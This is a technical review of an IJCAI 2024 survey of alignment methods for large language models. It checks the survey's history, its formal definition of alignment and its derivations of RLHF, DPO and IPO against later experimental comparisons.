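# "On the Essence and Prospect": the IJCAI 2024 survey of alignment methods for big models

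## The survey, its history of alignment and its formal definition

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. It began with worries about hypothetical future machines, but much of it now concerns systems already in use, especially large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. In *On the Essence and Prospect*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) surveyed the alignment methods that existed for such systems at the start of 2024. They considered it an open question how to align these systems. They first traced the origins of the idea of alignment and defined alignment mathematically, then tried to derive the existing methods from this account.

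*On the Essence and Prospect* has ten authors. Xinpeng Wang of Tongji University and Shitong Duan of Fudan University are equal first authors, and Xiaoyuan Yi and Jing Yao of Microsoft Research Asia are the corresponding authors. The other six come from those three institutions and from North Carolina State University and Tsinghua University. Wang and colleagues posted a 23-page preprint on 7 March 2024. A nine-page version appeared that August in the survey track of IJCAI, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

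"On the Essence and Prospect" defines a big model as a neural network with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on a massive amount of data. It distinguishes big models from small ones by two traits: performance improves steadily with size, and new abilities can appear unexpectedly past a certain size. Similarly, some harms get worse as models grow, and others appear only in large models. The survey argues for general alignment methods because, with risks changing in this way, a remedy for one known risk, such as toxic language, soon becomes inadequate.

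The mathematics uses two more terms. A policy assigns a probability to each response a model could give to a prompt, say 70% for a full answer and 30% for a refusal. A utility function gives each action a number, higher for actions the agent prefers. *AI Alignment*, the text of a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example. Offered either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. For a person with a utility function, this means that the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.9 times the utility of $5 million plus 0.1 times the utility of nothing. The utilities need not be proportional to the money. Multiplying them all by ten would not change the choice, which causes difficulties for the survey's measure of misalignment.

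### What changed between the two versions

The proceedings version shortens the preprint and also revises it. The preprint's third family of methods is in-context alignment, in which instructions or examples in the prompt steer the model. The proceedings version replaces this with "inference-time alignment", which covers any method that steers or corrects a model's output without changing its parameters. The broader name fits the contents better, because the preprint's in-context category already included some techniques in which a model checks and rewrites its own answers. Wang and colleagues also added Aligner, a separate module that corrects another model's responses, and dropped a long section on personalized alignment, which covered models that take on a particular personality or adapt to an individual user.

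Other changes correct errors in the preprint. The preprint describes Constitutional AI, a method in which a model generates its own preference data, as alignment "with human labels", which the proceedings version corrects to "without". More seriously, the preprint reverses the two agents in the formal definition of alignment. The preprint server lists only one version, so both errors remain in the text to which the proceedings version refers readers for the full account.

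### The four stages and their sources

Wang and colleagues divide the history of alignment into four stages. The first, from 1920 to 1960, covers fiction. It begins with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which brought the word "robot" into English and in which robots wipe out humanity. In 1942, Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" introduced the Three Laws of Robotics, which Wang and colleagues regard as the earliest value principle for AI.

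*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an essay in the journal *Science*, opens the second stage, which runs to 2008. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He argued that a machine that is fast and able to learn can escape people's control even if it is no more intelligent than they are. Checkers programs of the time learned to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. A machine that learned warfare from war games would pursue victory as the rules of the game defined it, and might win on points while the country was destroyed. A bottle factory set to maximize production could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that couldn't be sold.

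The survey quotes Wiener's demand that we be certain "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Its main text omits the condition Wiener attached to this demand in his essay, that the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene. Wiener worried about the ability to intervene as much as about the purpose, so the essay is also a forerunner of research on human oversight.

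According to the preprint, Wiener was the first to discuss the need to constrain the purposes of machines. The proceedings version omits this claim, which seems wise. In his essay, Wiener illustrated the point with much older stories, such as the sorcerer's apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", where a wish for £200 comes true as compensation for the death of a son. He also credited Samuel Butler, a Victorian novelist who died in 1902, with early predictions that machines might take control of mankind. These sources don't prove that anyone stated the problem of purpose before Wiener, but they do show that a history of the worry should start before 1920.

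The third stage, from 2008 to 2021, rests on weaker evidence. In the survey, it begins with the rise of neural networks and with a panel on the long-term future of AI, which the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008. The survey claims that safety and ethics were key technical challenges for the field from this point. The panel's own report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), gives a very different picture. It describes overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" and about any large-scale loss of control, and the panel even suggested outreach to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The report also notes that AI scientists openly found progress somewhat disappointing, and it never mentions neural networks. The panel did ask for more research on understanding and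 verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so it has some place in a history of safety. But the survey's timeline reflects what AAAI asked the panel to consider, which was machines that match or surpass human abilities, and omits the panel's conclusions.

Selman, one of the panel's two chairs, later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of lecture slides, that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He said that sentiment among AI researchers shifted about five years later, mainly because machine perception had started to work. On this account the third stage should begin around 2013 or 2014. That is also when, according to the survey, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI formally raised the alignment of superintelligence for the first time. The word "formally" is important because the survey's own timeline has the philosopher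 Nick Bostrom recommending philanthropic values for a superintelligence in 2003.

A more surprising omission is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that turned broad worries about AI into specific research problems. Neither the preprint nor the proceedings version of the survey cites it. Yet the survey relies for its division of alignment methods on two works that do, Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (2018) and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) by Leike, Krueger and colleagues. Carroll takes the definition of scalable supervision from *Concrete Problems*. The survey lists much the same problem, which it calls scalable oversight, among its seven challenges, but cites a 2022 paper for it.

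The fourth stage starts in 2021 with *Alignment of Language Agents*, in which researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, discussed the alignment of language models such as GPT-3. The preprint again includes a claim missing from the proceedings version, that DeepMind was the first to treat large language models as a type of agent. The year 2021 may be reasonable for the discussion of language model alignment, but the practice is older. The survey's own account of the methods includes work from 2020 in which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model on human preferences between summaries.

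### The definition and the measure of misalignment

For the definition, Wang and colleagues turn to expected utility, because research on value alignment started in reinforcement learning, where a numerical reward stands for the goal. Let H be a human and A an AI system, with utility functions U_H and U_A over a set Y of possible actions. For a language model the actions are responses. In the corrected version, A is aligned with H over Y if, for every pair of actions y₁ and y₂,

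U_H(y₁) > U_H(y₂) implies U_A(y₁) > U_A(y₂).

So whenever H strictly prefers one action, A must strictly prefer it as well. Where H is indifferent, A may have any preference.

The preprint gives the same condition but concludes from it that H is aligned with A. The difference matters when there are ties. Suppose H values three answers at 0, 1 and 1, and A values them at 0, 1 and 2. Every strict preference of H is also a preference of A, so A is aligned with H. But H is not aligned with A, because A prefers the third answer to the second and H does not. If H has no ties, the condition gives both agents the same order, so the direction makes no difference.

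"On the Essence and Prospect" connects this definition to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's description of an aligned A as one that "is trying to do what H wants". The two are not equivalent. An assistant that tries to do what H wants but misjudges what that is counts as aligned in Christiano's sense. Under the survey's definition, a single wrongly ranked pair makes a system misaligned, whatever it was trying to do.

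A yes-or-no definition gives no degrees, so the survey adds a measure:

L = E |[U_H(y₁) − U_H(y₂)] − [U_A(y₁) − U_A(y₂)]|

Here E stands for the average over pairs of actions. The quantity averaged is the absolute difference between how much H prefers the first action to the second and how much A does. The survey does not specify how to draw the pairs, although the choice affects the result. If disastrous responses are rare in the sample, a model's errors about them hardly affect the average.

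The survey cites Carroll as the source of the formula, but Carroll's paper, which works within expected utility maximization, contains no such formula. The definition may owe more to the first item in Carroll's bibliography, a formal statement of the alignment problem by Gordon Worley. Worley (2018) presented that statement in *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"* and argued that decision theory is too limited a basis for it.

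L is meant to measure departures from the definition, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions. In the following example, H values three answers at 0, 1 and 2, and each pair of answers is drawn uniformly with replacement.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Meets the definition? | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human H | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| First model | 0 | 10 | 20 | Yes | 8 |
| Second model | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | No | 0.49 |

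The first model ranks the answers exactly as H does. But its utilities differ from H's by 0, 9 and 18, and the mismatches over the nine ordered pairs add up to 72, so L, their average, is 8. The second model puts the second answer above the third, against H's preference, yet its L is about sixteen times smaller. The survey also mentions a stricter requirement, that U_A and U_H be identical, measured by the average of |U_H(y) − U_A(y)|. This measure has the same problem, since the average is 9 for the first model and about 0.37 for the second.

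The cause is that a utility function's scale is arbitrary. In Yudkowsky's example, multiplying every utility by ten did not change the choice. The first model differs from H only by the same multiplication, yet L counts this as misalignment. Adding a constant does not affect L, because the constant cancels when one takes differences. Rescaling both functions before comparing them, so that the worst answer has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, fixes the problem. The first model's L then falls to 0 and the second's to about 0.26, which puts the two in the right order.

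Rescaling does not remove every conflict between the definition and L. Suppose H values three answers at 0, 0.9 and 1. A model with utilities of 0, 0.1 and 1 ranks them correctly but has an L of about 0.36. A model with utilities of 0, 1 and 0.99 reverses the top two but has an L of only about 0.05. It isn't obvious that the definition deserves more trust than L here, because H barely cares about the difference between the top two answers, and the first model badly undervalues an answer that H likes nearly as much as the best one. A definition based on order treats every reversal as equally bad, while L reflects how strongly H prefers one answer to another. The survey presents L as a measure of the definition and does not discuss the choice between them.

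Wang and colleagues write that evaluating alignment means calculating L, but this is also a problem in practice because no one has access to U_H. The evaluations they list use substitutes such as benchmarks for toxicity or false statements, similarity to a reference answer, human ratings, and judgements by other language models. A reward model, which is trained to score responses as human judges would, is the closest substitute because it produces a number for each response, though that number is still an estimate and is on the model's own scale.

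It is also unclear whether people have a U_H at all. Carroll noted in 2018 that the utility framework doesn't properly account for people's limited information, time and reasoning ability. A complete solution would also have to weigh different people's values against each other and follow those values as they change, which Carroll thought impossibly hard. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values and the idea that rationality consists in satisfying preferences as far as possible. If they are right, even a model with an L of zero could miss part of what people value.

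### Two routes to alignment

The survey uses Carroll's division of the ways of reducing L into value learning and imitation learning. It cites Leike and colleagues alongside Carroll, but they split the problem into successive parts, the first of which is to learn a reward function from the user's feedback.

Value learning means learning a reward function that represents what people want and then training a model to score well on it. In the survey's general form, one has a dataset D of actions y with their true rewards r, and looks for the parameters φ of a reward function R_φ that make the average squared error as small as possible:

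minimize over φ: E [(r − R_φ(y))²], with (y, r) from D.

Often no true rewards are available, only examples of good actions. One can then train R_φ to score a good action y⁺ above other actions y by at least a margin α, with the loss max(0, α + R_φ(y) − R_φ(y⁺)). If the margin is 1 and the good action scores 2, an alternative that scores 0.5 adds nothing to the loss, while one that scores 1.6 adds 0.6. Standard reinforcement learning then trains the agent on R_φ. The survey places inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward from observed behaviour) and learning from human preferences under this formula. It also includes the Deep Q-Network, a system that learned to play video games, which stretches the term "alignment" because the system's reward was the game score and it learned nothing about what people want.

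Imitation learning has no separate reward function. The agent learns to copy approved behaviour. Let π be the policy that the approved examples display and π_θ the agent's policy, with parameters θ. The aim is

minimize over θ: D_f [π(y) ‖ π_θ(y)],

where D_f is an f-divergence, one of a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The most familiar member is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_θ(y)) over the approved examples. If the examples contain two kinds of answer in proportions of 80 to 20 and the agent produces them 50 to 50, the KL divergence is about 0.19, and it reaches zero when the agent also produces them 80 to 20. Since π is fixed, minimizing it comes down to making the approved examples as probable as possible, which is how language models ordinarily train on text.

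Wang and colleagues do not derive either formula from L, but both are easy to connect to it. For value learning, suppose the true rewards are H's utilities and the agent's utility function is R_φ. Then L cannot exceed twice the square root of the average squared error, so an error of 0.01 keeps L at or below 0.2. This bound holds only for actions like those in the dataset, and training against the reward may well lead the agent to different actions.

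Imitation needs a stronger assumption, because a policy is not a utility function. The usual assumption is that people are "Boltzmann rational", meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. The difference in utility between two actions is then the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the agent's utilities follow from its policy in the same way, an agent that copies H's policy perfectly has the same utility differences as H, and L is zero. But people do not reliably choose this way, and a copy of their behaviour includes their mistakes.

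Carroll compared learning a reward function with plain imitation in more detail than the survey does. A reward function represents a goal compactly, so it should carry over better to new situations, and people can inspect it more easily than a policy. It also allows an agent to outperform the people who supplied the data. However, optimization can magnify a small error in the learned reward into a catastrophic one. Plain imitation avoids much of this danger because the agent maximizes only its resemblance to the examples. For the same reason, it cannot surpass the people it copies, and it tends to generalize poorly. It can also pick up traits that make sense only in a human, such as Carroll's example of a machine that craves coffee in the morning.

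## How the three families of methods work

Wang and colleagues sort alignment methods into three families. Reinforcement learning methods train a model against a learned reward. SFT methods, named after supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses), train it directly on responses. Inference-time methods work only on the prompt or the output. The survey treats the first family mainly as value learning and the second as imitation learning. It also counts prompting, an inference-time method, as imitation.

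### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method in the first family is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements, and the training had three steps.

In the first step, the contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 such examples. Fine-tuning maximizes the average of log π_θ(y|x), where x is a prompt, y is the written response and π_θ is the model's policy. The survey's Equation 4 misprints this as the logarithm of the average probability, which would let a few well-learned examples make up for badly learned ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the average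 of the logarithms.

The second step trains a reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from the model. A ranking of four responses contains six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

−log σ(R_φ(x, y_w) − R_φ(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Behind this formula is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the model predicts the human choice with a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. This step is value learning in the survey's sense, because its product is a function that scores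 responses.

In the third step, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to maximize

E[R_φ(x, y)] − λ KL[π_θ(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x)].

Here the model generates the responses itself, and π_SFT is the reference model, the fine-tuned model from the first step. The reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy could drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. It could also collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF alone had lowered its scores on some public benchmarks. The survey's version of the objective omits this term.

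This objective has an exact solution, which is useful for checking the survey's mathematics. The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(R_φ/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A small λ magnifies the effect of reward differences on these probabilities.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept most of this procedure but replaced the human labels for harmlessness with an AI's judgements, guided by around ten written principles. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They then asked it to criticize each answer using one of the principles and to rewrite it. In their example, the model first recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then advises against doing so after the critique. They repeated the critique and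 rewriting with randomly drawn principles and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

Next, in the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model generated two responses to each harmful prompt, and an AI picked the better one according to a principle. A reward model was trained on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, and the remaining steps were the same as in RLHF.

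The survey is wrong that the model creates the preference pairs by revising its responses. The revisions are only examples for the first stage. Even the corrected phrase "without human labels" is too broad, since humans still provided the helpfulness labels.

### Why Equation 7 is not RLHF

Wang and colleagues try to merge the reward model and the tuning of the policy into a single objective. Their Equation 7 is

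minimize over φ and θ: TV[r* ‖ R_φ] + KL[π_θ ‖ R_φ] + λ KL[π_θ ‖ π_SFT],

where r* is the true reward and TV is the total variation distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. They label the first term value learning, the second RL tuning and the third imitation learning. If this were equivalent to RLHF, it would connect the most important alignment method of the time to both routes at once. But getting there takes several substitutions, and they change the problem.

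The preprint's first substitution replaces the reward model's logistic loss with the margin loss 1 + R_φ(y_l) − R_φ(y_w). With rewards between 0 and 1, this equals |1 − R_φ(y_w)| + |0 − R_φ(y_l)|, as if every preferred response had a true reward of 1 and every rejected one a true reward of 0. Suppose a contractor ranks response A above B and B above C. The original loss gives B a reward between the other two. Under the new loss, the terms for B's reward in the two comparisons cancel out, so any reward from 0 to 1 fits B equally well.

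For the policy, the survey replaces R_φ with log R_φ and adds an entropy term, which favours spreading probability over many responses. The expected log-reward plus the entropy equals −KL[π_θ ‖ R_φ], which explains the second term of Equation 7. This treats the rewards as probabilities, but real reward models also produce negative numbers, which have no logarithm. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their rewards so that the contractors' own responses scored zero on average.

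RLHF and Equation 7 have different solutions even when the rewards look like probabilities. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and let λ be 0.1. RLHF multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(0.8/0.1), or about 2,981, which gives it a probability of about 0.9997. The policy terms of Equation 7 are smallest when each answer's probability is proportional to R_φ^(1/(1+λ)) · π_SFT^(λ/(1+λ)). The odds are then 9^(1/1.1), or about 7.4, which gives the better answer a probability of about 0.88. As λ approaches zero, that probability approaches 1 under RLHF but 0.9 under Equation 7, because Equation 7's second term fits the policy to the rewards rather than maximizing them.

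Minimizing Equation 7 over φ and θ together also creates a problem, because the second term shrinks whether the policy moves towards the rewards or the rewards move towards the policy. If the policy is at 50/50 and the rewards are at 0.9 and 0.1, changing the rewards to 0.5 and 0.5 brings that term to zero without improving the policy. The first term resists such a shift but does not rule it out. RLHF, by contrast, finishes training the reward model before it starts to change the policy, and the standard formulation in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise holds both the reward model and the reference model fixed.

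So Equation 7 is best read as a loose analogy. The survey's broader point that RLHF combines value learning with some imitation doesn't depend on this equation, because the KL penalty in the ordinary objective already discourages the policy from moving far from an earlier model.

### Fine-tuning on responses and preference pairs

The simplest SFT methods use only good examples. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of instructions and responses. They assumed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which format to use when responding to people. Other methods in this group, such as Self-Instruct, have a language model write most of the examples.

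Good examples alone don't tell a model what to avoid. Chain of Hindsight, another method from 2023, labels preferred responses "Good" and rejected ones "Bad" during training, and then asks for a "Good" response when the model is in use. The survey's general form for the SFT family, Equation 8, uses the rejected responses more directly:

minimize over θ: −E[log π_θ(y_w) − log π_θ(y_l)].

Wang and colleagues read this as imitating the preferred behaviour while unlearning the rejected behaviour. The unlearning term is what separates the objective from ordinary fine-tuning, but it also leaves the objective with no lower bound. The loss falls by another 2.3 every time the rejected response becomes ten times less probable, so a model can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by making rejected text less likely, whatever happens to the rest of its language.

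Rafailov and colleagues tried this form of training, under the name "unlikelihood", as a baseline. It was usable for the simple task of writing positive film reviews but failed on summarization, where one of the summaries they print consists almost entirely of the word "when". They therefore left the method out of their summarization and dialogue comparisons. Equation 8 describes what many SFT methods have in common, but it needs some kind of limit to be usable.

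SLiC-HF, which the survey also covers, sets one such limit with a margin, γ. Its loss combines max(0, γ − log π_θ(y_w) + log π_θ(y_l)) with a term that keeps a chosen reference text probable. With γ set to 1, a pair stops contributing to the first term once the preferred response is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, gets its limit from RLHF itself. They began with the exact solution of the RLHF objective and solved it for the reward:

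r(x, y) = λ log [π*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] + λ log Z(x).

Here π* is the best policy and Z(x) is the number that makes its probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. (The survey writes the reward as proportional to the first term, which overlooks that Z(x) is added.) Putting the difference into the loss for the reward model gives

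L_DPO = −E log σ(λ log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_SFT(y_w|x)] − λ log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_SFT(y_l|x)]).

Direct preference optimization trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The KL penalty no longer has its own term and, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, enters only through the reference model.

For example, before training on a single pair of responses, π_θ and π_SFT are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. If λ is 0.1, the number inside σ is then 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), or about 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

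For each pair, DPO moves the model in the same direction as Equation 8, but weights the update by how badly the model still orders the pair. In the example, the weight is σ(−0.139) = 0.465, slightly less than the 0.5 at the start, and it shrinks towards zero as the gap widens. Rafailov and colleagues credit this weight with preventing the collapse they saw in the unlikelihood baseline.

But the weight never quite reaches zero. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed that, as a result, the best DPO policy can give a rejected response a probability of zero, however large λ is. This happens when the data always favour one response over another, because the Bradley–Terry model can then fit them perfectly only with an infinite difference in reward. Such data arise easily by chance. If 80% of people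 prefer the first response and only three are asked, all three will prefer it about half the time. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same explanation, that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. Its loss is

L_IPO = E[(log [π_θ(y_w|x) π_SFT(y_l|x) / (π_θ(y_l|x) π_SFT(y_w|x))] − 1/(2λ))²].

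The logarithm measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response, and the loss is smallest when this shift equals 1/(2λ). When λ is 0.1, the target is 5, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 148, and IPO penalizes any larger shift. In the worked pair the shift is 1.39, which is still below this target. For two responses that start out equally likely, where people always prefer the first, IPO gives the first a probability of 0.993 when λ is 0.1 and 0.62 when λ is 1. DPO pushes this probability towards 1 in both cases.

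The survey prints the IPO loss with a minus sign in front, so minimizing it would drive the model away from the target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write the loss without the minus sign, as does *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025).

Their experiments used toy problems with three or four possible actions, which show that the mechanism is real but not how much it matters for a language model. They also suggested that RLHF may suffer less from it because, in practice, reward models do not fit the data perfectly and so never produce the infinite rewards that the data seem to imply.

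This makes DPO hard to classify. It contains a reward, λ log(π_θ/π_SFT), and the subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Wang and colleagues acknowledge the implicit reward but file DPO under imitation learning, because training adjusts the policy directly on responses. That rule is reasonable for classifying methods by what training changes, but it is less informative about the goal of training, since DPO and RLHF have the same best policy when the reward model fits the preferences as well as possible. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that this holds even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as a best-fitting reward exists.

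### Steering a model without training it

Many users can't retrain the models they use, because it costs too much or they have no access to the parameters. The simplest inference-time method is to instruct the model to behave well. Lin and colleagues (2023) developed URIAL, which puts a general instruction and three examples in a consistent style before the user's question. They had found that aligned models mainly learn a style of language that people like, which supports the assumption behind LIMA. If so, a few examples of that style might achieve much of what fine-tuning does.

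On-the-fly Preference Optimization (OPO) retrieves the norms relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt, because a fixed prompt can't cover values that differ between places or change over time. Editing the collection of norms changes the model's behaviour.

Other methods work on the output. RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference) has the model evaluate its own text during generation. If the evaluation is poor, the model goes back and searches for a better continuation. Aligner passes the first model's finished answer to a second model, which copies what is good and corrects the rest. The first model can remain a black box, but the method requires training the second.

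Wang and colleagues connect prompting to imitation learning by drawing on Xie and colleagues (2021), who treated learning from examples in a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, the model has learned many hidden concepts in pretraining, such as the manner of a polite assistant or of an angry forum, and the examples in the prompt are evidence about which one applies. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 10% and the forum with 90%, and each example is five times as likely under the assistant concept as under the forum concept. Three examples multiply the odds by 125, which raises the assistant's probability to about 93%. The model then answers mostly in the assistant's manner, though its parameters haven't changed.

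To present prompting as a form of imitation learning, the survey starts in Equation 10 from the KL divergence between the desired and the actual joint distribution of prompts, responses and concepts. It splits this into a term for responses given the concept and a term for the concept itself, then drops the second term and freezes the parameters. The equation's second line minimizes the resulting expression when it should maximize it. More seriously, imitation learning works by adjusting the parameters, so once they are frozen, only the choice of prompt is left to optimize. The Bayesian account may well explain why examples work, but the equation doesn't show that prompting is a form of imitation learning. It also doesn't apply to RAIN or Aligner, for which the survey gives no derivation.

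### Images and individual users

The survey treats multimodal and personalized alignment as extensions of these methods. In research on models that handle both images and text, "alignment" traditionally meant matching the two, but it now often means following instructions. MiniGPT-4, for example, connects an image encoder to a language model by training a single layer between them. For image generators, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted RLHF by asking people whether pictures matched their prompts. Wang and colleagues note that such work has largely neglected values and social norms. Personalized alignment, which only the preprint covers, uses prompts or fine-tuning to vary a model's style, emotion, reasoning and opinions. Wang and colleagues warn that this could reinforce users' existing beliefs and make them dependent on the model.

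## The seven challenges and the survey's verdicts, checked against later evidence

Wang and colleagues list seven research challenges and use them to judge each family of methods:

- **Efficacy:** how accurately a method achieves the intended goal without introducing unintended biases.
- **Generalization:** whether a model stays aligned across times, cultures and contexts.
- **Data and training efficiency:** the cost of human labels and of computing.
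- **Interpretability:** how well people understand what alignment does to a model and how the model makes decisions that involve values.
- **Alignment tax:** the loss of capability that alignment causes.
- **Scalable oversight:** how to supervise systems much more capable than the people in charge of them.
- **Specification gaming:** a model can satisfy the simple stand-in that developers use for their real goal in a way that defeats the purpose.

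The table combines the verdicts from both versions of the survey. A blank means that the survey gives no verdict.

| Challenge | Reinforcement learning | SFT | Inference-time methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Effective | Relatively poor | Depends on the model's own abilities |
| Generalization | Relatively good, but cost limits adaptability | Limited | Hard to apply to different scenarios (preprint only) |
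| Data and training cost | High, with unstable training | Cheaper and more stable, but needs better data | No training or labelled data |
| Interpretability | Unresolved | Worse than RLHF | |
| Alignment tax | Difficult trade-off | | Avoided |
| Scalable oversight | Limited by cost | | Hard to apply (preprint only) |
| Specification gaming | Unresolved | | |

The survey confuses two problems when it says that the cost of RLHF limits its "scalability" and files this under scalable oversight. Even if RLHF were cheap enough for the largest models, people would still be unable to judge answers beyond their understanding.

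### SFT against reinforcement learning

According to Wang and colleagues, SFT learns values only implicitly, so it generalizes less well than RLHF and therefore performs worse. They leave open whether it could catch up. Their SFT family includes both plain fine-tuning and preference methods such as DPO, so the verdict has to be tested separately for each.

A month after the preprint, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) published *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, an extensive comparison of DPO with PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to put safety before helpfulness. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, PPO reached a safety rate of 99.5% and DPO only 55.4%. DPO did worse partly because the preference data did not resemble the model's usual responses. Fine-tuning the model on the safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%. Repeated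 rounds of DPO, in which the model generated new responses and a reward model labelled them, raised it to 99.9%, although the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a dataset containing a single comparison, in which response A beats response B. DPO's loss is at its lowest once B's probability is zero, even if the model gives A a probability of 10% and gives 90% to a third response that nobody has judged. A reward model can also overrate unfamiliar responses, but PPO generates such responses during training, so the KL penalty applies to them.

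The gap was widest in competitive programming. On one set of contest problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% after plain fine-tuning and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none and produced many meaningless fragments of code. Plain fine-tuning clearly beat DPO here, which counts against the survey's decision to give both a single grade.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on the same data from each of five preference datasets. PPO's average score over 11 benchmarks was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. It did better on coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3 points) but worse on truthfulness (2.5 points). The choice of data mattered far more, with average scores for DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

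A later experiment helps explain the gap. DPO normally learns from a fixed set of responses ("offline"), while reinforcement learning keeps generating new ones from the current model ("online"). Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied only how often DPO updated the model that generated its training responses. They also ran GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, and started all runs from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

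| Training | Maths problems solved (Math500) | Win rate on open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Online DPO learns its reward as implicitly as offline DPO does, yet it performed about as well as GRPO. This counts against the survey's explanation and suggests that how recent the training responses are matters more than whether the reward is explicit. However, online DPO needs a reward model or an answer checker to label the new responses, so it loses some of the simplicity that the survey praises in SFT.

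For plain fine-tuning, the best-known evidence supports the survey. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on one version of a task and tested it on another. In a card game where the model had to combine four cards to make 24, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. A navigation task used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed card game from 11.5% to 15.0%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. In navigation, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of individual steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

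Chu and colleagues still found SFT necessary before reinforcement learning, because it stabilized the format of the model's answers. Their rewards came from an automatic checker, so the experiment tests reinforcement learning in general rather than RLHF.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) offers an explanation based on models' internal features. Fine-tuning quickly adds highly specialized features, whereas reinforcement learning mostly preserves the model's existing representations. Switching off a small set of the features involved made the reinforcement-trained models worse, and amplifying them in base models improved performance on tasks outside the training data.

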